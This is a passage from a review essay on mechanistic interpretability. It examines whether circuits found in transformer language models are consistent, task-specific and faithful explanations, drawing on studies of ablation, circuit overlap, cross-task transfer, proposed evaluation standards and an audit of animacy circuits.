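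The copying circuits fit the first row best. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to below 0.5% in the rest, which would be surprising if the model had a complete second pathway. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* leaves open the possibility of independent pathways, because nobody has yet removed several of its circuits together. Ablation can also send misleading signals into a second pathway and stop it from working, so the drop in accuracy doesn't rule one out.

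Other studies interpret differences between circuits as differences in mechanism. Franco and colleagues did so for IOI prompts with different name orders, and the signals they traced partly support this interpretation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* objects that they did not test whether the circuits transfer. Rai and colleagues found transfer failures on IOI, which favour a real difference, but most were in one direction only, so one circuit may contain the other. A double dissociation within the task would settle the question. Removing the edges exclusive to either name order would then break only the prompts with that order. This result should also recur when the researcher extracts the circuits again, because a difference that appears in only one run of the search is probably due to chance.

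*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports an intermediate case in CodeLlama-13B. It found one circuit for a task given by instructions and another for the same task given by examples. The two shared 62.7 per cent of the smaller circuit's edges, and the shared edges alone performed well above chance. The study reasonably concludes that the mechanisms overlap, but the overlap score doesn't show whether the remaining edges distinguish instructions from examples.

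Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control the model, since any of several equivalent circuits might do that. A claim of specificity is harder to defend this way, because it is about which particular parts belong to a task. If another run would have returned different parts, the researcher should repeat the search, keep the parts that appear in most runs, and measure specificity on those.

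### When the score prefers the worse circuit

One might hope to choose between competing circuits by taking the most faithful. Geng and colleagues tested whether this works. They compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task, scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, and then measured on new prompts how often it gave the model's answer. (For the later-year task, they checked instead whether the answer was a valid year.)

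On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit with worse behaviour had the better score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method. The average loss in these cases was only 1 to 2 percentage points. Some disagreement is unavoidable on prompts where two answers are nearly tied.

The type of ablation made a much bigger difference. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped edges in and out of a published circuit for the later-year task. When they ablated with activity from other prompts, choosing by score gave the worse circuit in 4.4 per cent of pairs. When they ablated with zeros, it gave the worse circuit in 53.4 per cent, and the chosen circuit was worse by an average of 26 points.

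They attribute the wrong rankings to the altered conditions in which the circuit has to run, since a circuit may score well only because it tolerates the replacement signals. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had consistently ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5 per cent of the groups of connections they considered, typically the inputs to a single part.

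This is good evidence that the missing signals contribute to the errors. But the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it would help to know how often the same procedure could overturn a *correct* ranking. Restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not have computed. Geng and colleagues judge circuits by their answers, so even the better circuit in a pair may reach those answers differently from the model.

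## Whether parts shared by many tasks can explain one of them

Even if every search returned the same circuit for a task, the model might use the circuit's parts for other tasks too. Li and Subramani treat this as a problem, for roughly the following reason:

1. An explanation of one task must say what the model does differently on that task.
2. A list of parts that the model uses on every task does not say this.
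3. So a circuit made of such parts does not explain the task.

The first premise depends on what the researcher wants to know. Only a difference between two tasks can explain why a model answers one prompt with a name and another with a number. But a full explanation of how the model arrives at the name includes every step, including those that other tasks share. An explanation of how a calculator finds a square root has to mention the adder, even though multiplication uses it too. In the processor that Jonas and Kording studied, the shared adders would have been a better explanation than the transistors whose removal stopped only the game Donkey Kong.

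The second premise is true if every task uses all of the parts and the researcher only lists them. But suppose that three tasks have the circuits $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,c\}$. Each task then has its own combination of parts, even though every part is shared by two tasks. The specificity gap would not detect this, because removing $\{a,b\}$ takes at least one necessary part from each task, so all three fail and the gap is zero. A shared part may also pass on different information in each task, which a list of parts leaves out.

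The conclusion therefore holds for a bare list of universal parts. It doesn't follow for a circuit whose parts have known roles and connections.

### The case for shared parts

Arguably, a good explanation should reveal the parts that tasks share. If a model handled every task in its own way, researchers would need a separate circuit for each, and the collection would be no easier to understand than the model itself. If the model instead builds many abilities from a few reusable operations, such as detecting a repeated word or copying a word into the answer, then understanding how it performs one task helps predict how it performs others. Li and Subramani suggest that reuse may partly explain why models generalise, in which case the shared parts deserve study in their own right.

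*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave an early example by comparing indirect object identification (IOI) with Colored Objects, a task in which the prompt describes objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 different attention heads in the two GPT-2 Medium circuits, 25 (78 per cent) belonged to both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and end with "mover" heads that copy a word into the answer, as in GPT-2 small, but they direct the movers differently. In IOI, "inhibition" heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, other heads direct them towards the right colour by passing on which object the question is about.

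GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues intervened on these heads and a fourth, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so that all four attended to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This gain is not very surprising, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The more telling result is that redirecting the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and that the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts.

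Two comparison tasks overlapped much less with IOI and Colored Objects. The circuit for choosing a later year shared three of its 18 components with IOI and four with Colored Objects, and the circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 with both. The Jaccard overlaps are roughly 7 to 10 per cent. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it already seemed to require a strategy similar to IOI's, so the 78 per cent overlap is weak evidence of how common such sharing is.

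*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compared three tasks that are more obviously alike, in which GPT-2 small continued a sequence of numerals, number words or months. The three circuits shared a head that seems to detect members of an ordered sequence, one that passes this information to the final position, and one that helps produce the next member. Removing any one of these heads lowered a circuit's performance by 28 to 73 per cent, depending on the task.

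Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks with the rest of the model ablated. The table gives the logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Circuit left running | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81 | 48 | 114 |
| Number words | 87 | 81 | 104 |
| Months | 44 | 32 | 80 |
| IOI | −7 | −16 | −9 |

The IOI circuit is a good control here. It included every MLP block and a head that all three sequence circuits needed. That head recognises repeated words of any kind. These general-purpose parts were evidently not enough to continue a sequence.

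Lan and colleagues also removed the 80 to 90 heads of a sequence circuit from Llama-2-7B. The model then failed at 98 to 100 per cent of two-digit additions, compared with about 33 per cent when they removed 100 random heads. They took this to suggest that counting and arithmetic share circuits. Without a test on an unrelated task, the failures could equally mean that almost everything the model does depends on these heads.

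### Ten ways to edit a string

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied tasks whose relationships are known exactly. They trained a small transformer to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they found a circuit of individual neuron outputs. The circuits contained between 13 and 39 per cent of all such outputs.

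Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting (moving the first symbol to the end) overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, while random circuits of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.09. The circuits for joining two strings in their original order and in the opposite order overlapped most, at 0.46, but they are so large that random circuits of their sizes would overlap by about 0.22. Overlap therefore roughly increases with the similarity of the operations. Circuits for less similar operations also overlapped more than these random baselines, perhaps because they all rely on some of the same general-purpose units.

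The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped a lot but got at most 27 per cent of answers right on each other's tasks, and usually almost none. The circuit for repeating a string twice copied it once with 90 per cent accuracy, but the copying circuit never correctly repeated a string. Rai and colleagues found the same one-way transfer between longer and shorter sums.

A circuit can also appear to transfer between two tasks because their answers are similar. Swapping the first and last symbols of a string leaves the rest unchanged, so a circuit that only copies will get most of the string right. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the copying circuit on the swapping task, its agreement with the full model was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.01 on the symbols where the two tasks' answers differ.

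However, the test method may partly explain this failure. Mondorf and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside the copying circuit with its average on copying prompts. That average may still carry the instruction to copy, so averaging over prompts for several operations would be a fairer test.

Neither the circuit for repeating nor the one for reversing could do the "echo" task, which adds a second copy of the last symbol. Their accuracies were 6 and 0 per cent, but the two circuits combined reached 78 per cent. This suggests that the model can combine existing operations into new ones, although combining the circuits also reduced accuracy on reversing from 96 to 10 per cent. A useful control would be to test the repeating circuit on echo after adding an equally large set of random neurons instead of the reversing circuit.

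### Telling a shared algorithm from general infrastructure

Li and Subramani object that all three studies treat shared parts as a sign of a shared algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those parts. In their own data, component circuits for addition and for science questions overlap heavily, though a model is unlikely to answer science questions by adding. If circuits for unrelated tasks overlap as much as circuits for related ones, the overlap isn't evidence that the related tasks share an algorithm.

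The objection applies most clearly to the study by Mondorf and colleagues, whose ten operations are all related. It applies less to the work of Merullo and colleagues, whose comparison tasks overlapped much less, or of Lan and colleagues, who used IOI as a control. The findings may also be compatible, because most of the overlap Li and Subramani found comes from MLP blocks, which Merullo and colleagues did not include when they compared IOI with Colored Objects. A model could share its attention heads among similar tasks while using the same MLP blocks for all tasks.

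If tasks share an algorithm, the overlap between their circuits should rise with their similarity. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for this in five models. They compared circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and five that require reasoning or knowledge. The median edge overlap was 0.15 between two tasks about form, 0.11 between two of the other tasks, and 0.11 between one of each kind, so overlap barely distinguished the two groups. But when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks, circuits from both groups did better on tasks from their own group. Similar tasks may therefore share a mechanism even if their circuits overlap little more than those of dissimilar tasks.

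Naganna and colleagues propose another sign, based on circuit size. They reason that if symbolic sums, word problems and code shared only a large pool of generic neurons, overlap would keep rising as the circuits grew. Instead, the overlap peaked at a fairly small circuit size and then fell, which suggests a compact core of shared neurons. But a few neurons the model needs for every task would produce the same peak, so this test also needs an unrelated task for comparison.

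A shared algorithm also requires the parts to play the same role in each task. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gives the most convincing example. An attention head attends to earlier words whose "key" vectors match its "query" vector at the current position. The researchers gave Llama-70B a list and asked it to find, say, the fruit. They then copied the queries of 79 heads into a run with a different list and a request for a vehicle. The model picked the fruit from the new list 86 per cent of the time. Copying the same heads' queries worked 84 per cent of the time for picking out people by profession, but only 4 per cent of the time for finding rhymes.

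These heads select items from lists rather than helping with every task that involves reading a list. Sen Sharma and colleagues searched for such heads separately in six tasks and then disabled each set. Accuracy fell below 23 per cent on the four tasks that required selecting an item, but stayed at 90 per cent for counting items and 99 per cent for checking whether an item was present. The heads would therefore seem unspecific if the four selection tasks were compared with each other, but highly specific if they were compared with counting. Describing the heads as selecting items that fit a description accounts for both results, and it explains each selection task better than a list of parts unique to that task would.

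The mechanism still has limits, because copying the queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list. Further experiments indicated that, with this order, the model marks the matching items as it reads them and mostly relies on those marks.

Successful transfer between tasks is further evidence that they share an algorithm, unless they share only an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) transferred a set of heads between two tasks with yes-or-no answers and found positive effects. It acknowledges that the heads might help weigh the evidence in both tasks, or might only help produce the "yes" or "no". The same doubt applies to any pair of multiple-choice tasks. Testing the heads on the same problem with a different answer format would help resolve this doubt.

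The overlap between the parts used for different tasks can also predict when a model will succeed, whereas parts that are equally active on every prompt could not. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on sums written in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87 per cent for digits, 36 per cent for English words, 18 per cent for Spanish and 7 per cent for Italian. Models whose circuits for English sums overlapped more with their circuits for digits were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian.

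The pattern also held for individual problems. When a problem written in words barely engaged the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. When the circuit was more engaged, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. This is what one would expect if the shared circuit is necessary but not sufficient. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that shared units do not establish a shared computation. One could test for a more general explanation by checking whether engagement of an unrelated task's circuit predicts success equally well.

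### The same parts with different signals

The connections between a model's parts, and the information those parts pass to each other, may be specific to one task even when many tasks share the parts. An attention head could then be involved in many tasks and still do something particular in each.

Li and Subramani's results are consistent with shared components carrying task-specific signals. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so two tasks may use the same MLP block but different features inside it. Gemma 2 2B lost 28 per cent more of its original accuracy on a task when that task's own circuit of learned features was removed than when other tasks' circuits were. The difference was 30 per cent for circuits of neurons, and there was none for circuits of components. The size of the circuits may explain part of the contrast between components and the smaller units.

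Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, provide more direct evidence. They identified the words that the output of each attention head made more likely in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found heads whose words described the task. One such head produced words such as "cities" when the task was to name a country's capital, and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. On average, 73 per cent of these task-describing heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples.

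To test whether the signals mattered, Yang and colleagues copied the heads' average activity into a prompt that did not state the task, such as "Japan:". Activity from other prompts about capitals made the model more likely to name the capital, whether those prompts used instructions or examples. Activity from prompts about a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have this effect, although the two tasks shared some of the heads. The successful transfers show that this failure was not just a side effect of copying activity between prompts. The heads contributed about 10 to 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task.

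Sen Sharma and colleagues similarly found that the heads for selecting the first or last matching item also worked on the other selection tasks, but the queries copied from these two tasks transferred poorly. The queries may combine a description of the item with information about which task to perform. Franco and colleagues' IOI signals were likewise often specific to one language, even when the components recurred across languages.

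The differences can also be in the connections. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* cites a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues in which the model reused the original circuit for variants of the IOI prompt but added connections from the input. Someone who compared only the components would have missed them.

The table lists tasks that share parts but differ in one respect at a time. Few of the usual measures would detect all of these differences.

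| Measure | Different combinations of parts | Different connections | Different signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between lists of parts | Yes | No | No |
| Specificity gap from removing whole parts | Not always | No | No |
| Running one task's parts on another task | Yes | No | No |
| Running one task's edges on another task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing neurons or features inside a part | Not always | No | If different units carry the signals |
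| Copying a part's activity from one task to another | No | No | Yes |

Removing a whole part removes every signal it carries, so we can't tell from the damage which signal mattered. Running the part on another task doesn't help, because it then computes its output from the new prompt. Testing individual edges can identify different connections only if the test blocks all other edges, and even then an edge may carry different information in each task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore limits its conclusion to edges and leaves open whether features inside a component are specialised.

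A list of parts can also make two tasks look more different than they are. When Merullo and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads for IOI were also among the top ten for Colored Objects. In the larger GPT-2 XL, none were, yet several of the IOI heads also acted as mover heads on Colored Objects. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks may use the same algorithm without relying on the same heads.

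## What a claim should show before it counts as a task-specific explanation

A circuit's parts can help explain a task even if many other tasks use them, provided researchers know what the parts do. Finding parts that matter for only one task may not explain how the network performs it. Whether a circuit counts as a task-specific explanation therefore depends on what the researcher claims about it. The table lists five claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each seems to need.

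| Claim | Test | Control | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts matter for the task | Ablate them and measure the damage | Many random sets of the same size and type, from the same layers | Every loss, how close it came to guessing, and the result under a second type of ablation |
| The parts suffice for the task | Ablate everything else | Random circuits of the same size | The type of ablation, and agreement with the model on its errors as well as its correct answers |
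| The model uses them across its examples | Find a circuit for each prompt and measure the overlap; run transfer tests between kinds of prompt | The overlap expected from random circuits with the same mix of parts | The spread across prompts, and which prompts the study left out |
| They are specific to the task | Ablate them on other tasks, close and distant, and ablate those tasks' circuits on this one | Other tasks' circuits, adjusted to do equal damage to their own tasks | The full grid of losses |
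| Each part has the stated role | Predict what will happen when its activity changes or moves to another prompt, then try it | Activity from a prompt that differs only in irrelevant ways | Whether the answer itself changes as predicted |

A task-specific explanation makes all five claims. A paper that claims only that some parts matter needs evidence only for that claim, but it should not say that the circuit is how the model does the task. The order of the claims does not mean that one implies another. For example, one of two duplicate mechanisms can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. A part can also have a well-supported role without being specific to one task, like the mover heads that GPT-2 Medium uses for both names and colours.

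Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, explain why claims about roles need their own evidence. The same ablation result can fit several accounts of what a part does, and even correct accounts of every part may not show how the parts depend on each other. In their example, while a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor region show activity that predicts the movement. This activity quickly recovered after experimenters briefly silenced one half, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each half can apparently hold the plan alone and restore it in the other, which the fact that both halves hold the plan would not have shown.

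In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) state a similar requirement as axioms. An interpretation has to approximate what the network computes, and do so compositionally, so that the descriptions of the parts combine into a description of the whole.

### Selective damage without a transferable computation

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether attention heads that matter selectively for one kind of problem also carry the computation needed to solve it. The study covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of simple problem (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers, dates and clock times), with factual recall as a sixth category. Quirke zeroed each head and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. For each kind of problem, Quirke then selected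 the five heads whose removal caused the largest drop relative to the drop on the worst-affected other kind.

Quirke judged the selected heads cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and problem. In two others, removing the heads also did broader damage, and the other three failed the test. The test is stricter in one respect than Li and Subramani's specificity gap, because it uses the worst-affected other task instead of an average. But Quirke selected the heads for their selectivity, and each kind of problem had only 25 prompts, so the scores would probably be lower on new prompts.

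The heads for clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B were among the most promising. The problems ask what time it is some number of hours before or after a given time. Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486, a factor of about 1.6. Quirke then tested when the leading head's output mattered. Restoring its normal output while the model read the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing it, but restoring it only at the answer repaired 6 per cent. This is what one would expect if the head registers whether to add or subtract.

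Quirke tested that role by copying the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the activity carried the instruction to add, the answer to the addition prompt should have become more likely. Its log-probability rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. On its own, this result would look like successful transfer of a computation.

The control ruled that out. Quirke also copied the head's activity between prompts that asked for the same computation in different surface forms, so that there was no new operation to transfer. The corresponding score rose by 1.338, a factor of about 3.8. Subtracting the control from the original effect gives

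$$1.209 - 1.338 = -0.129,$$

which leaves nothing to attribute to addition. Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The head seems to have carried general information about the prompt it came from.

Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations that involved a computation, and none showed clean transfer. The paper gives details for eight heads or groups of heads that were active while the model processed the prompt. For three, the controls changed the scores about as much as the real transfer did. For the other five, the real transfer had almost no effect or moved the answer in the wrong direction.

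Selectivity can also depend on what the researcher measures. Qwen's arithmetic heads were selective for arithmetic when measured by log-probability. But when Quirke checked the answers, ablating these heads turned 9.2 per cent of answers from right to wrong on 120 arithmetic prompts and 10 per cent in the worst-affected other category, which was mostly clock problems.

These results don't show that the heads lack the computation, because the transfer test may not be able to detect it. Quirke checked whether it could by adding a known task signal to a Qwen prompt that did not fully specify the task. This raised the success rate from 27 to 80 per cent, but the same signal never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a signal overrode the instruction in only one of three training runs. The clock test also required overriding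 an explicit instruction, since the subtraction prompt still contained the word "before", which every other head could read. Sen Sharma and colleagues did override an explicit request in Llama-70B, but they copied the queries of 79 heads, whereas Quirke moved at most five. The heads that Quirke tested may each carry part of an instruction that only a larger group can replace.

### Proposed standards and where they disagree

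Interpretability has no agreed standard for task-specific explanations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes four "mechanistic unit tests" for a circuit. The effect of intervening on it should persist under irrelevant rewording, disappear on closely matched prompts where the mechanism should not apply, leave other behaviour intact, and exceed what simple baselines achieve on the same budget. The paper also plots a "specificity frontier", which shows the effect on the target against the damage elsewhere as the intervention gets stronger. This would help with a problem in Li and Subramani's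 data, where removing a large component circuit ruined several tasks at once. Researchers could use the curve to compare circuits at a strength where performance has not reached the floor for either one. So far the evidence for the tests is slight, with only one controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2. There the tests exposed failures involving wording and negation that measuring only the effect on the target had missed.

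*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a much broader evaluation with five dimensions:

- whether attribution scores match the real effects of interventions;
- how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for;
- whether the finding is stable across random seeds, settings and paraphrases;
- causal validity, which covers necessity, sufficiency and specificity;
- whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model's behaviour.

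Researchers should report all five, including failures and comparisons with baselines. For specificity, the review divides an intervention's effect on the target task by the sum of its effects on the target and control tasks. In the invented model, removing task 1's circuit lowers performance by 0.70 on task 1 and 0.60 on task 2, so the score is 0.70/1.30, or 0.54. This is barely above the 0.50 it would be if the removal harmed both tasks equally. With ten equally affected tasks, the score would be 0.10, so a score means little unless the reader knows the number of controls. A researcher who used only unaffected tasks as controls would get a perfect score of 1.

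The review's closest measure of consistency is "behavioural coverage", the share of prompts on which intervening on the circuit has a noticeable effect. This does not measure whether the same parts recur from prompt to prompt. A circuit that merges two mechanisms, $\{a,b\}$ for half of the prompts and $\{c,d\}$ for the rest, would have perfect coverage because removing it affects every prompt. The rewording test in *When Circuits Are Too Broad* could miss the same problem if it checks only that the effect persists. Both proposals include specificity, but they would still need a separate test of consistency.

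Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that better scores would not be enough. A score records what changed when researchers intervened, and it supports a claim about a mechanism only under certain assumptions, such as that the circuit includes every relevant pathway and that patching does not activate a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that links the evidence to the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Researchers claiming specificity would have to state, for instance, that they assume the comparison tasks are representative, an assumption that fails for the Donkey Kong transistor.

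Lin and Liu's audit of ten interpretability papers found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them partially. Five papers used a score as causal support without separating it from those assumptions, and three more did so in part. But Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, one person coded them, and some codes are debatable. For example, the audit records no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, although they searched for subsets of heads that would violate their own completeness criterion and reported finding some.

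A second audit, by two coders, found no dedicated sections in 30 papers. This is weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear. They also agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57 per cent of the papers. Lin and Liu say their position does not depend on how common the problem is, and the argument for disclosure holds without the counts.

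Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sets the most demanding standard for controls. Eftekharizadeh tests whether a model that explains its own answer reuses the information that led to that answer. Models saw a multiple-choice question and were told that an expert had picked a particular wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. In one of them, a direction in the model's activity predicted the suggested option very accurately ($R^2 = 0.95$). Intervening on this direction during the explanation had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry.

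With only the random direction as a control, this would have counted as a positive result. But Eftekharizadeh also used the same procedure to fit a direction to scrambled labels, so that it could not represent the suggested option. That direction still reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Under the proposed standard, only the effect beyond what such a control produces counts as evidence, and Eftekharizadeh concluded that this excess was not enough to support the claim.

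This result suggests a limitation of the random sets that Li and Subramani and the review use as controls. A random set of parts doesn't come from the search that picked the circuit, so it can't reveal parts that the search would pick regardless of the task. One could instead randomly choose which prompt in each pair counts as clean, run the same search, and ablate the circuit it returns. If that did nearly as much damage as ablating the real circuit, much of the real circuit's apparent necessity would come from the search method's bias toward certain parts. This check would be especially useful for EAP-IG, whose component circuits look similar across tasks.

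Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much to decide in advance. Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods and decision rules before analysing the test data. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes that researchers register a prediction before they even generate the test data, then intervene at several strengths and check whether the result holds on unfamiliar inputs. By contrast, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers statistical guarantees that remain valid when researchers watch results arrive, adjust their test sets and search for counterexamples. The approaches seem compatible, because a registered prediction limits which claims a researcher can make after seeing the data, while the guarantees limit the errors caused by deciding when to stop as results come in.

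*SteerCheck* (2026), which audits methods for steering a model's behaviour, holds that a negative result cannot be interpreted until researchers have shown that the test can be passed. It therefore starts with positive controls chosen in advance, which passed in two model families. Eftekharizadeh similarly takes a failed control to show only that a claim is "not established". A specificity gap of zero needs the same caution. The gap can be large, as it is for Li and Subramani's neuron circuits for addition, but this does not show that it could have been large for component circuits that contain most of a model's MLP blocks.

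### An audit of the animacy circuits

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* is a good paper to check against the five claims because it includes more controls than most. The task is to complete sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. The measure is the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things. The study covers GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

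| Claim | What the study found | What it did not report |
|---|---|---|
| The parts matter | Removing the 20 top-ranked edges cut faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06; removing any other set of 20 that it tried left at least 0.58 | Results under a second type of ablation |
| They suffice | Circuits with about 2 to 13 per cent of the edges reached 85 per cent faithfulness, far above random circuits | Whether the circuits reproduce the model's errors |
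| The model uses them across examples | Three samples of prompts gave circuits with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0; transfer to other animacy tests was uneven | Circuits for individual prompts |
| They are specific | No test outside animacy | The effect of removing them on other tasks, and of removing other tasks' circuits on this one |
| Each part has the stated role | Early parts carry information about the verb, and later MLP blocks push the answer towards people or things | Interventions that test these roles |

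The evidence for necessity and sufficiency is strong, but it applies only to prompts on which the models succeeded. Each model got both sentences right for 45 to 50 per cent of the pairs, and the study discarded the rest. The paper acknowledges that the circuits therefore can't explain why the models fail on the discarded pairs.

The high overlap between circuits from three samples shows that they are stable under resampling, but not that they are consistent across prompts. The transfer tests are more informative because they used new sentences, new answer words (names of people, places and organisations), or both. When only the answer words changed, the circuits were right on 69 to 89 per cent of pairs.

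On new sentences, GPT-2's circuit scored 95 per cent with the original answer words and 5 per cent with names, but the new sentences all call for a person. A circuit that favoured people whenever the answers were common nouns, and disfavoured them whenever the answers were names, would produce almost exactly these scores without tracking animacy. Adding new sentences that call for a thing would test this. The paper also lists faithfulness scores for the new sentences, but in all four models they match the scores on the original sentences to two decimal places, so the accuracy figures are probably more reliable.

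The paper asks whether the circuit is "task-specific or general-purpose", meaning whether it works on other animacy tests. Success on those tests would support calling it an animacy circuit, but would not show that the same edges are unimportant for tasks unrelated to animacy.

A close control could use sentences that all call for a person but differ in the kind of person. "The victim was examined by the" suggests a doctor, and "The victim was arrested by the" suggests an officer. If removing the 20 edges also destroyed this distinction, "passes on the meaning of the verb" would describe them better than "handles animacy". That seems quite possible, because one of the most important edges runs from the input to the first MLP block and probably matters for many tasks. The full GPT-2 circuit also connects 109 nodes, about 70 per cent of the model's components.

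The paper's conclusions are mostly as limited as its evidence. It says it has not found *the* circuit for animacy and calls its account of what the parts do preliminary. It shows that one set of edges matters and that a larger set suffices, for one kind of sentence and for the prompts the models get right. Citing it as a task-specific explanation of how models represent animacy would be a mistake.

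### Arbitrary thresholds, cost and different purposes

One objection to any such standard is that its thresholds are arbitrary. The 85 per cent faithfulness threshold that defined the animacy circuits has no special justification, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* concedes that its own thresholds may lack theoretical grounding. Quirke's labels illustrate the problem. Removing Llama's heads for clock arithmetic reduced performance by 0.763 on clock problems and by 0.454 on the worst-affected other kind, and Quirke called this clean. Removing Mistral's heads for number properties reduced performance by 0.543 and 0.240 respectively, and Quirke called this broad, although the drop on the other kind was smaller both in absolute terms and relative to the drop on the target.

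Since Quirke published the losses as well as the labels, readers can choose a different threshold. Better statistics would not remove the need to choose one. The guarantees in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* can show how precisely researchers have measured an average effect, but not how large it must be. Comparison with a control is less arbitrary than choosing a threshold. If copying addition into a prompt has no more effect than copying an irrelevant difference, the claim of transfer has no support under any threshold.

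A second objection, raised in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that a full evaluation could take too much computation for large-scale studies. The basic tests take less than that suggests, at least for small models. Cross-ablating six tasks' circuits with 200 prompts per task takes $6 \times 6 \times 200 = 7{,}200$ runs of the model for each combination of search method and circuit size. Quirke's whole study needed about 60 to 80 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that finds a circuit and runs six diagnostics on it in four lines of code.

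Software does less to reduce the human work of designing close control tasks, building matched pairs of prompts and thinking of rival accounts of what each part does. The work of finding rival accounts grows with the number of parts, so it makes sense to check consistency and specificity first, then study roles only in circuits that pass both checks or in shared parts that look interesting in their own right.

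Convenient tests can also create false confidence. Seth and colleagues note that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so even a default setting is a substantive choice. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recommends minimal guidelines that researchers can revise, and warns that a study may seem rigorous merely because it passes a checklist. Hu and colleagues prefer principles that researchers revisit as their evidence changes. For example, researchers who find low consistency among neurons might look for a stable pattern among groups of neurons before rejecting the mechanism.

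Perhaps the most serious objection is that people who want to monitor or edit a model may not need an explanation. The forum post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* describes a dispute between two interpretability researchers. Neel Nanda favours pragmatic work on real models, judged by empirical feedback, even if researchers' understanding is partial. Leo Gao favours the long-term search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient, because he hopes deeper understanding will still apply when models change.

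Monitoring a model requires a signal that reliably predicts the behaviour on new prompts and seldom gives false alarms. The model need not use that signal to produce the behaviour, so ablation may be irrelevant. Editing a model requires an edit that has the intended effect and leaves other abilities intact. An edit can be specific in this sense even if the part it changes is shared by many tasks, because it might change only one signal inside that part. *SteerCheck* suits this purpose well because it compares steering directions only after matching them for how much they disturb the model's output on unrelated inputs.

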